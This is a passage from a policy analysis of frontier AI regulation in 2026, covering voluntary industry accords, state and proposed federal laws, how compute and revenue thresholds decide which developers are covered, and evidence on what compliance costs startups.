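On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the signatories. Under the accord, each company would strengthen its internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) notes that it is not legally enforceable.

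The voluntary accord fits the pre-emption theory better than any earlier episode. Companies signed it as calls for tighter guardrails were mounting, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) observes. Nearly all the leading American developers took part, and in survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, broad participation reduced support for a law more than ambitious promises did. The president also presented the accord as a sign that the industry was policing itself.

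Even so, the accord can't explain why Congress hadn't already acted. Early that same morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations on a Senate bill were at a standstill. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that the parties hadn't agreed on a text and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Trump had also opposed regulation before anyone signed the accord. The accord may still affect what happens next. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, so supporters of a bill can cite it as easily as opponents can. A wavering senator who gave the accord as a reason to wait would be better evidence of pre-emption.

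The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In France, the EU AI Act already imposes stricter duties on the largest models, so there is little regulation left for the call to forestall. It could matter more in countries that have yet to legislate, but after a month it is too early to tell.

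### Policies as trials for later law

Defenders of voluntary policies reject the pre-emption argument because they see these policies as an early stage of regulation rather than an alternative to it. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out part of this case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If-then commitments are conditional promises of the kind found in most frontier safety policies. Companies can try them out and correct them quickly, whereas a legislature that writes the wrong test into a statute may take years to change it. Governments can then adopt the ones that work.

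Wildeford compares the process to the history of aviation, in which airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before regulators made them compulsory. He also points to the courts, where a judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do. A precaution that most developers take can therefore become a standard for the rest even without a new statute. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly warns companies about the June 2026 order, saying that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become standards of care. Its advice is useful evidence because its clients would bear the consequences if it were wrong.

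The state laws are the best support for this view. Companies' existing policies did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing binding rules, which require frameworks on many of the same subjects. The laws also add duties that a company can't easily impose on itself. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and all three states can fine them. Illinois will also require independent audits.

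Yew and Judge could reply with an argument they cite from Rodrigo Ochigame, a critic of earlier corporate work on AI ethics. He argued that technology companies like purely voluntary practices best, followed by legal requirements for technical adjustments that don't seriously reduce profits. On this reading, a law that lets each company set its own risk thresholds is a good second choice for the companies, and their policies helped them get it.

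The state laws are consistent both with the view that company safety policies forestalled regulation and with the view that they gave legislatures a model for it. Deciding between these views requires knowing what the legislatures would have done without any policies to copy. They might have written something stricter, like SB 1047, or they might equally have passed nothing, because a legislature without technical staff would have struggled to devise the tests and thresholds itself. The evidence that company policies shaped the content of the laws is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they prevented any laws.

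Wildeford doesn't think governments should stop at voluntary commitments. Companies can drop their promises, as Google did in 2025 with a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and competition tempts them to cut corners. Aviation had decades to turn practices into rules and could learn from its crashes. AI is advancing much faster, and its worst accident might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Wildeford concludes that binding rules will probably be necessary, and may be needed sooner than the usual process would produce them.

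### Whether the forgone rules would have been better

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from January 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. SB 53, which took effect that month, requires neither. The first audits of safety frameworks under state law will now take place in Illinois in 2028. If audits work, the veto delayed their benefits by at least two years, during which models improved a great deal. But the delay may have done little harm if auditors would have lacked reliable methods in 2026.

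Wildeford argues that legislators who regulate early have to guess at harms that nobody has studied properly, and that a bad rule can block something valuable. He gives the example of American environmental reviews, which have delayed clean energy projects for years even though the law requiring them was meant to protect the environment. He also argues that excessive caution has slowed the spread of driverless cars, which are probably safer than human drivers.

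Federal licensing is harder to judge because no detailed proposal came close to adoption. Under a licensing system, the government could stop a dangerous release, which no company policy guarantees. It could also stop harmless ones, or favour companies with good connections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration's private arrangement was already becoming a "de facto licensing regime". If so, the country may have some of the drawbacks of licensing without its usual protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

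### Attempts at federal override

While the states were legislating, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried repeatedly to displace their laws.

| Date | Proposal | State laws affected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Most laws restricting AI models or automated decisions, for ten years and later five | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
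| Late 2025 | Clause in the defence bill | State AI laws | Dropped |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws that federal agencies choose to challenge | In force, but displaces no law by itself |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations | Laws on AI development and others imposing "undue burdens" | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Not enacted |
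| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws | No committee vote before the election |

The moratorium would have blocked state laws and given the public almost nothing in return, and all but one senator who voted chose to remove it. Republicans then considered adding a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the plan, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The White House proposals of March 2026 were somewhat narrower. They would have let states keep general laws on fraud and child protection but stopped them from regulating AI development, which the administration called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports.

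The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, combined pre-emption of state laws with binding federal duties. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization within a year and every six months after that. The organization would check whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its precautions were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the draft resembles the state laws in most respects. Developers would have 15 days to report most safety incidents, much longer than New York or Illinois allows, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

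Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards, according to Roll Call. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, replied that the bill would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal attempt so far, but wanted a narrower override of state law and stronger federal powers before Congress passed it. Obernolte and Trahan later supported the FRONTIER Act.

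*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft bill that senators were negotiating. The draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and override state AI laws. A company could appeal a block to a federal court. The negotiators faced two problems that had little to do with faith in companies' voluntary policies. Senators disagreed about who should test the models, and Cruz had already cancelled one committee session to concentrate on child safety.

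In the autumn, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a separate framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws with a single standard. By early December, Congress had not enacted Cantwell's framework or any of the other proposals.

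### Override as a substitute for self-regulation

A federal override of state AI laws could now do more for companies than their safety policies have. A safety policy can only reduce the demand for new laws, while an override also removes existing ones, even if a state's voters strongly support them. But an override needs a majority in Congress and, outside the budget process, usually 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents can demand something in return.

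Their demands help explain why the proposals have changed so much since 2025. Congress wouldn't accept a bare moratorium, so later drafts included audits, incident reports and, in the Senate, a power to block releases. A company that supported the Great American AI Act would be accepting more outside scrutiny than California now requires. It would gain uniform rules, and for three years no state could add to the ones on model development. Companies might prefer an override on these terms to the state laws, but they would still be regulated.

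In March 2025, OpenAI proposed combining a voluntary arrangement with relief from state laws, which would spare AI companies far more regulation. The White House Accord and the unpublished framework provide the voluntary part, but companies still don't have the relief from state laws. The December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state laws, which may make some legislatures hesitate, but Illinois still passed the strictest of the three state laws a few months later.

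*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of how a company that creates general-purpose AI interacts with specialists who adapt it for particular uses. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both of them, and the creator then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. In the model, a weak standard for the specialists alone can leave the technology less safe than no standard at all, perhaps because the creator leaves more of the safety work to them. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together. An override of state law that left states free to regulate only the use of AI, while developers had only voluntary duties, would resemble the arrangement that backfires in the model.

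## How thresholds decide which developers a rule covers

A government that wants to bind only the largest AI developers needs a test to identify them. If the test works, the burden argument is much weaker, since a startup exempt from a law has few direct costs from it. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers how California should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues devote a section to thresholds, which are common in other areas of law. American labour law, for example, exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500,000 from some record-keeping. Most risks rise gradually, so any fixed threshold will treat some nearly identical developers very differently.

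### What each threshold measures

Bommasani and colleagues group thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself or its impact on the public. They also ask when a developer will know that a rule covers it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the measurement.

Rules use training compute, which Bommasani and colleagues class as a cost, as a proxy for how capable a model is and therefore how dangerous it might be. Its advantages are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, and the data centre operator may be able to confirm the figure. But a model's training compute is only loosely related to its capability and impact. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A model can also perform better by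 computing for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to its training total. A model that hardly anyone uses counts the same as one with a hundred million users if both took the same compute to train. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if legislators use a compute threshold at all, it works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

Training cost measures much the same effort in money and serves as a proxy for the developer's size. SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million, on the theory that anyone who can spend that much on a model can also afford to comply with a law. New York's legislature used the same figure in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

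A threshold based on a model's cost is difficult to define because legislators have to decide whose costs to count. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on examples of reasoning from one of its own larger models. They think the final training run probably cost less than $1,000. The research behind the examples very likely cost millions, and all the related research and development at both companies would come to nearly $1 billion.

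Revenue is a proxy for ability to pay that companies already calculate and their accountants check. But it is unrelated to danger, so a revenue threshold alone would cover any large firm that did a little AI work. A headcount threshold could miss frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which have fairly few employees. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry differs from others.

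A threshold based on development spending, meaning everything a company has spent on AI over some period, partly meets that objection. It covers a laboratory that relies on investors' money and leaves out an oil company that trains one modest model. But it can miss an efficient developer that does dangerous work cheaply. It also requires deciding which spending to count. The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer that spends more on safety reaches the threshold slightly sooner.

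Capability thresholds depend on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can find software vulnerabilities that an attacker could use. They come closest to measuring what worries legislators, and most companies' own safety policies already use them. But a developer learns the result only after training the model, which is too late to comply with any rule about how to train it, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. A developer might also stay below the threshold by not testing thoroughly. Thresholds based on impact, such as the number of users, take effect even later, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use the model.

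### The lines in four laws

The European Union uses compute alone to identify the models it presumes to pose "systemic risk". California, New York and the FRONTIER Act use compute to define a frontier developer, then use money to decide which frontier developers owe the heavier duties. New York adopted this design only in its 2026 amendment, which Governor Hochul had made a condition of signing the original RAISE Act, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts. The table draws on Gluck for SB 53; on the text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), for the RAISE Act; and on the bill text and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* for the FRONTIER Act.

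| Law and tier | Training compute | Money | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | None | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| SB 53, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| SB 53, large | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
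| RAISE Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | Publish a transparency report, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, large | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Also publish and follow a framework, summarise internal risks, register, and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | Publish a transparency report, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
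| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register and pay fees |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

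The lowest American tier imposes few duties. In New York, a smaller frontier developer's transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus the company's website and a way to contact it. A developer can comply by including these facts in the model card it already publishes. New York's attorney general can seek the act's main civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would risk little. The FRONTIER Act's enforcement provisions are harsher on small firms. They allow penalties of up to $1 million a day against any frontier developer, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of its developer's revenue.

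### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical developers offer their models in Europe, California and New York. The first is a university group that has trained a model with 10^24 operations. The second is a startup that has trained one with 2 × 10^26 operations, had $20 million of revenue over the past three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI. The third is identical to the second, except that its revenue was $60 million. The fourth is a laboratory that has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It had $10 billion of revenue over the three years, much of it recent, and spent $15 billion on AI.

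| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Documentation and copyright duties | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Startup, $20 million revenue | Systemic-risk duties | Transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Transparency report, incident reports | Transparency report, incident reports |
| Startup, $60 million revenue | Systemic-risk duties | The same as at $20 million | The same as at $20 million | Also a framework, an annual audit and registration |
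| Laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | Also a framework and internal-risk summaries | Also a framework, internal-risk summaries and registration | All of these duties, plus a verification organization |

The university group could multiply its training compute by 100 and still have no obligations under the American laws. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state that do academic research on AI models, regardless of model size, but California does not. The group has obligations in Europe only because it has put its model on the market. The definition in the European Union's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

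European law treats the startup much like the laboratory. The startup must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 compute threshold, or of learning that it will, though the European Commission's *Article 52* allows it to argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The threshold doesn't take into account whether a company is small enough to find these duties hard to bear. The state laws are much gentler on the startup, since its $60 million of revenue is far below their $500 million threshold.

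The third row of the table shows how arbitrary a threshold can be. For a company that has spent $1.5 billion, an extra $40 million of revenue hardly changes what it can afford and doesn't change its model. But under the FRONTIER Act, that revenue would bring an annual audit and a framework the company must follow. The startup would cross the threshold once its revenue averaged about $17 million a year. It would then have 90 days to comply, or until a year after the bill became law if that was later. Almost any company that spends $1 billion on AI and sells a product or service would fall into this tier.

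The state and federal thresholds can also rank companies in opposite orders. A firm that earns $600 million a year from another business and spends $300 million on a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be a large developer in California and New York. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be in the lowest tier because it hadn't spent enough. Its duties would shrink if the bill passed, since Trahan's office says the override of state law is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois statute.

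Most AI startups are unlike these four developers because they build products on other companies' models. Companies that only use, license, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The burden argument for these companies therefore has to rest on indirect costs.

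### How many models the compute lines cover

A fixed compute threshold will cover more developers as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the world's total computing power for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of another forecaster's 3.4 and the 6.3 they found in historical data, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.

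They then assigned 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers would release. They divided this compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They drew models at random until they had used up the compute for each size, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

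| Models covered | Median forecast for 2026 (90% interval) | Median forecast for 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the model by running it for 2020 to 2023, and its intervals contained every observed count. This supports the model less than a test on other years would, because they had used data from the same years to set its parameters. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published the same spring, gives a similar forecast. It projects about 30 models over 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 under slower and faster assumptions, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

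No complete count for 2026 exists to check these forecasts against. Epoch AI publicly lists 33 models that it estimates at 10^25 or more and another 22 that it can't rule out, but the newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of that year was 45, so the forecast for the European threshold looks reasonable so far. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 by Epoch's estimates. A third model, Grok 4, was the largest training run that Epoch knew of in September 2026, at about 5 × 10^26. That total of three is at the bottom of the forecast range of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025, and far below the 24 forecast for the end of 2026.

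The low count probably owes more to secrecy than to an overly high forecast. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list have no numerical estimate, and only nine have one that Epoch considers precise. The list also omits newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows it testing in November 2026. CSIS took a lower total from Epoch's estimates, about eighteen models above 10^25, which suggests how much the count depends on which guesses one accepts. Enthusiasm for ever larger training runs did cool for a time, though, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment that followed the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

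The number of companies matters more to the burden argument than the number of models. Twelve developers account for all 33 models on the list. Most are large companies such as Google, Meta, Huawei and Saudi Aramco, or laboratories with billions of dollars in backing. Mistral and Inflection come closest to being startups, and both are on the list only for models between 10^25 and about 2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

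This could change if the thresholds stay where they are. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, 27 will exceed 10^27, and 3 will exceed 10^28. About two-thirds of the models above the American threshold of 10^26 would have used at most a tenth of the training compute of the largest model. Some of their developers would be well behind the leaders, and would probably be smaller companies too.

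### Revenue as the only test

Appenzeller and Perault write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a stake in how the law treats them. They object to compute and cost thresholds because both apply while a company is developing a model, when a startup and a large company are doing much the same thing. A startup has to spend heavily on training to compete. A $100 million cost threshold can therefore cover a company with few staff and no customers, particularly if regulators count the research before the final training run, which Appenzeller and Perault estimate can be as much as 90 percent of the true cost.

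They add that such thresholds go out of date quickly. In 2023, the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Two years later most commercial models were larger, and some open ones had up to 670 billion. A revenue threshold avoids these problems because revenue comes later, once a company has customers and can pay for lawyers and auditors.

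Revenue partly indicates which developers can afford compliance, and California and New York both use it to decide who faces their heavier duties. It works badly for a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell. If such a laboratory had spent $12 billion and trained a model with 10^27 operations, a rule based only on revenue would exempt it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would put it in their lowest tier, and so would the FRONTIER Act, because its upper tiers require both revenue and spending.

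If the laboratory used the model only internally, it wouldn't even have to publish a transparency report in New York or under the FRONTIER Act, since that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report critical incidents. But someone could steal the model, or the laboratory could lose control of it, before any revenue came in.

A company with little or no revenue may still be able to afford to comply. If compliance again costs $2 million a year, the startup with $20 million of revenue and $1.5 billion of spending over three years would pay $6 million in that time. That is 30 percent of its revenue but only 0.4 percent of its spending. Appenzeller and Perault could answer that investors gave the startup its money to build models, and that spending any of it on compliance helps larger rivals. That objection is serious for a company that has raised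 $30 million, but much less persuasive for one that has raised more than $1 billion.

The level of a threshold matters as much as its type. Appenzeller and Perault say a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold would probably still separate startups from larger companies, and they criticise a $5 million threshold in Colorado. A $100 billion threshold would exempt the hypothetical laboratory with $10 billion of revenue and cover mainly companies that were enormous before they took up AI. A rule that applied to companies with at least $500 million of annual revenue or $1 billion of AI spending would spare the small startups that a16z is worried about without exempting the rich laboratories.

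### Ways around a threshold

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by stopping training before reaching it, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it hadn't. Epoch's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and an underestimate of that size would mean the model exceeded 10^26. Regulators who can't inspect a data centre's records must largely rely on developers to say whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier AI law in New York left this decision to the companies it regulated, and that widespread "null compliance" followed.

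A model can also fall below the compute threshold through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended act has no such clause. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and distills it into one with 5 × 10^24, it still has duties under the act for the larger model. But it could sell only the smaller one, which the act doesn't treat as a frontier model even if it is nearly as capable.

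Two companies might also split the training of a model. Suppose one uses 8 × 10^25 operations and another, with no common owner, adds 4 × 10^25. New York's act counts both stages when deciding whether the model is a frontier model, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. On a literal reading, the model is a frontier model but neither company has any obligations for it, although a court might take a different view.

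A company could avoid a revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in one firm and its sales in another. To prevent this, all three American texts also count affiliates' revenue. New York defines an affiliate by control, "directly or indirectly", so a subsidiary counts, but an independent startup in which a large company holds a minority stake may not. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake. The bill's three-year window, though, makes it harder to escape a tier by delaying a few months' sales.

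### Moving the lines

Someone has to adjust a fixed threshold as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would require a review at least every two years. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Raising the thresholds would help smaller developers if training runs grew as Kumar and Manning expect.

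The Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds, however. Under the bill, they should cover the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms, but better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, when a new developer could build an equally capable one without being covered. If the first model was dangerous in 2026, the new one would be dangerous too, unless defences had improved.

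European regulators have more freedom to change which models are covered. The AI Office can move the 10^25 threshold in either direction, according to Kumar and Manning, and its grounds for designating a smaller model include test results and having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Office to models that the threshold misses. This flexibility means that a developer below the threshold can't be sure it will stay exempt. In New York, the new office that administers the RAISE Act can recommend changes to the law in its annual reports from 2028, but the act gives it no express power to alter the thresholds.

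A threshold set relative to the largest training run would adjust automatically as that run grew. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload steady, and developers who fell behind would no longer be covered. They point out that such a rule makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how it compares with the frontier rather than on its absolute size. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run. Based on Epoch's figure for Grok 4, the threshold in September 2026 would have been about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but a larger unannounced model would have raised it without other developers knowing. A government could solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing only the resulting threshold.

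## What rules cost startups

Thresholds determine which developers must obey a rule. The burden argument also depends on how much compliance costs and whether exempt firms bear some of that cost. Economists have studied both questions in other industries, but they have little more than rough estimates for frontier AI.

### The fixed-cost formula

If a requirement costs every firm F dollars a year, a firm with an annual budget of B dollars spends F/B of its budget on compliance. That share halves when the budget doubles, so a requirement that is a minor expense for a large company can be a serious expense for a small one.

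A reporting duty that takes 1,140 hours at $100.61 an hour, for example, costs about $115,000, which is 3.8 percent of a $3 million budget and about 0.01 percent of a $1 billion budget. Both inputs appear in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The $115,000 illustrates the formula but isn't the cost of any actual law, because the hours are a language model's estimate for a federal reporting rule and the wage is what California's economists assumed for lawyers when they estimated the cost of a different rule.

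Most duties also have a cost that grows with the firm, since a company with more models has more to test and document. If that cost is a fraction v of the budget, the total cost is F + vB and its share of the budget is F/B + v. Because v is the same for every firm, it cancels when we compare a small firm with budget b to a large one with budget B. The gap between their shares is F(1/b − 1/B), or about 3.8 percentage points in the example, however large v is. A rule whose cost is proportional to budget can therefore be expensive without favouring large or small firms.

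The fixed cost can also differ between companies. A large company can give the work to its own staff, while a startup may have to hire a consultant. California's economists estimated that the first year of a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. Rinehart points out that cybersecurity consultants charge about $148 an hour; at that rate, the same work would cost $17,760. The extra cost also depends on what a firm already does. Anthropic's existing practice largely matched SB 53 when the company endorsed the bill, so the law added little to its costs, whereas a newcomer would have to write its first framework from scratch.

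### Compliance costs across American firms

Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that compliance costs' share of spending rises and then falls as firms grow, rather than falling steadily as it would if all those costs were fixed. They scored 19,636 work tasks from a database of occupations by how closely each was related to regulation, which told them roughly how much of each occupation's work is compliance. They then applied the scores to pay data from about 1.2 million establishments for 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was 1.34 percent by their narrowest definition and 3.33 percent by one that includes tax work, according to the working paper by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023).

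The share of wages spent on compliance peaked in firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47 percent greater than in the smallest firms and 18 percent greater than in the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1 percent of wages on compliance, for example, firms with 500 employees would spend about 1.5 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms also asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did when hiring for the same occupation.

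Trebbi and Zhang attribute the rise to tiering, because many rules exempt small firms until they grow. They attribute the fall to fixed costs, since large firms can give compliance work to specialists who do it more cheaply. They also tested whether inspectors treat small firms more gently and found no evidence that this mattered. Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in these results. Fixed costs favour the largest firms, as the burden argument holds, but tiering has more than offset them for the smallest. The heaviest burden falls on firms that have outgrown their exemptions but aren't yet large enough to spread the cost.

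The measure probably understates what new firms pay. It covers wages and, in one version, equipment, but not separately the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. It also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and accountants. Industry surveys put outside advisers at only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, but a ten-person startup without a lawyer on staff may depend on them much more. The data also cover only existing firms, so they miss those that the rules discouraged from starting.

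Small firms fare much worse in a study published by the National Association of Manufacturers (2023), a lobby group. It estimates that federal regulation in 2022 cost manufacturers $50,100 per employee if they had fewer than 50 employees and $24,800 if they had 100 or more. Environmental rules account for the whole difference, at $40,700 per employee in the small firms and $12,500 in the large ones. Without those rules, the small firms pay less per employee than the large ones, $9,400 against $12,300. A software startup has no factory emissions to control, so the totals are a poor guide to what regulation costs it.

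### Evidence from European privacy law

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more closely than any other recent rule for digital businesses. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. It lets people see and delete the data that organisations hold about them. Firms must audit how they use personal data, report breaches within 72 hours and, in many cases, obtain consent. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater.

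*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviewed studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), most of which found that it hurt firms, especially small ones. Jia and colleagues compared venture investment in technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after enforcement began. The number of European deals fell by 26 percent, and young companies and those that handled data were affected most. Koski and Valmari compared the accounts of nearly 267,000 European and American firms. They found no statistically significant effect on profit margins overall, but margins fell by 1.9 percent in data-intensive sectors such as banking and communications. In Britain, Koutroumpis and colleagues found that the industries the privacy regulator scrutinised most had 12 percent less entry and 13 percent more exit than others.

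Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked Android apps on Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019 in a study that NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022) summarises. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before enforcement of the GDPR began, and 600,000 immediately afterwards. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent. Of the 650 German developers the researchers surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was ready.

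Waldfogel thinks the apps that left the market matter much less than the ones that were never launched. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), he explained that the apps that left had few users, which is why their developers didn't bother to make them comply. Together they had only about 3.3 percent of the market. But nobody can predict which new apps will succeed. If an app has one chance in a thousand of earning $5 million and otherwise earns nothing, it is worth $5,000 on average, so a compliance cost of $10,000 will stop its developer from launching it. If a thousand developers make the same calculation, consumers lose one very good app along with 999 poor ones. The data fit this account, since the number of new apps that became highly successful also fell by about 40 percent.

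It is uncertain how much of this the GDPR caused. A good study compares firms that a law covers with similar firms that it doesn't, but the GDPR applies to anyone with European customers. Waldfogel and his colleagues couldn't find a convincing group of unaffected apps anywhere in the world, so they compared the market before and after the law. Some of the change they found may come from Google's own clean-up of its store, although less complete data for Apple's store show similar changes. The comparison of European and American venture deals has a control group, but the law may have affected American deals too. If investors moved money from Europe to America because of the law, the study counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain, and so overstates the damage to Europe.

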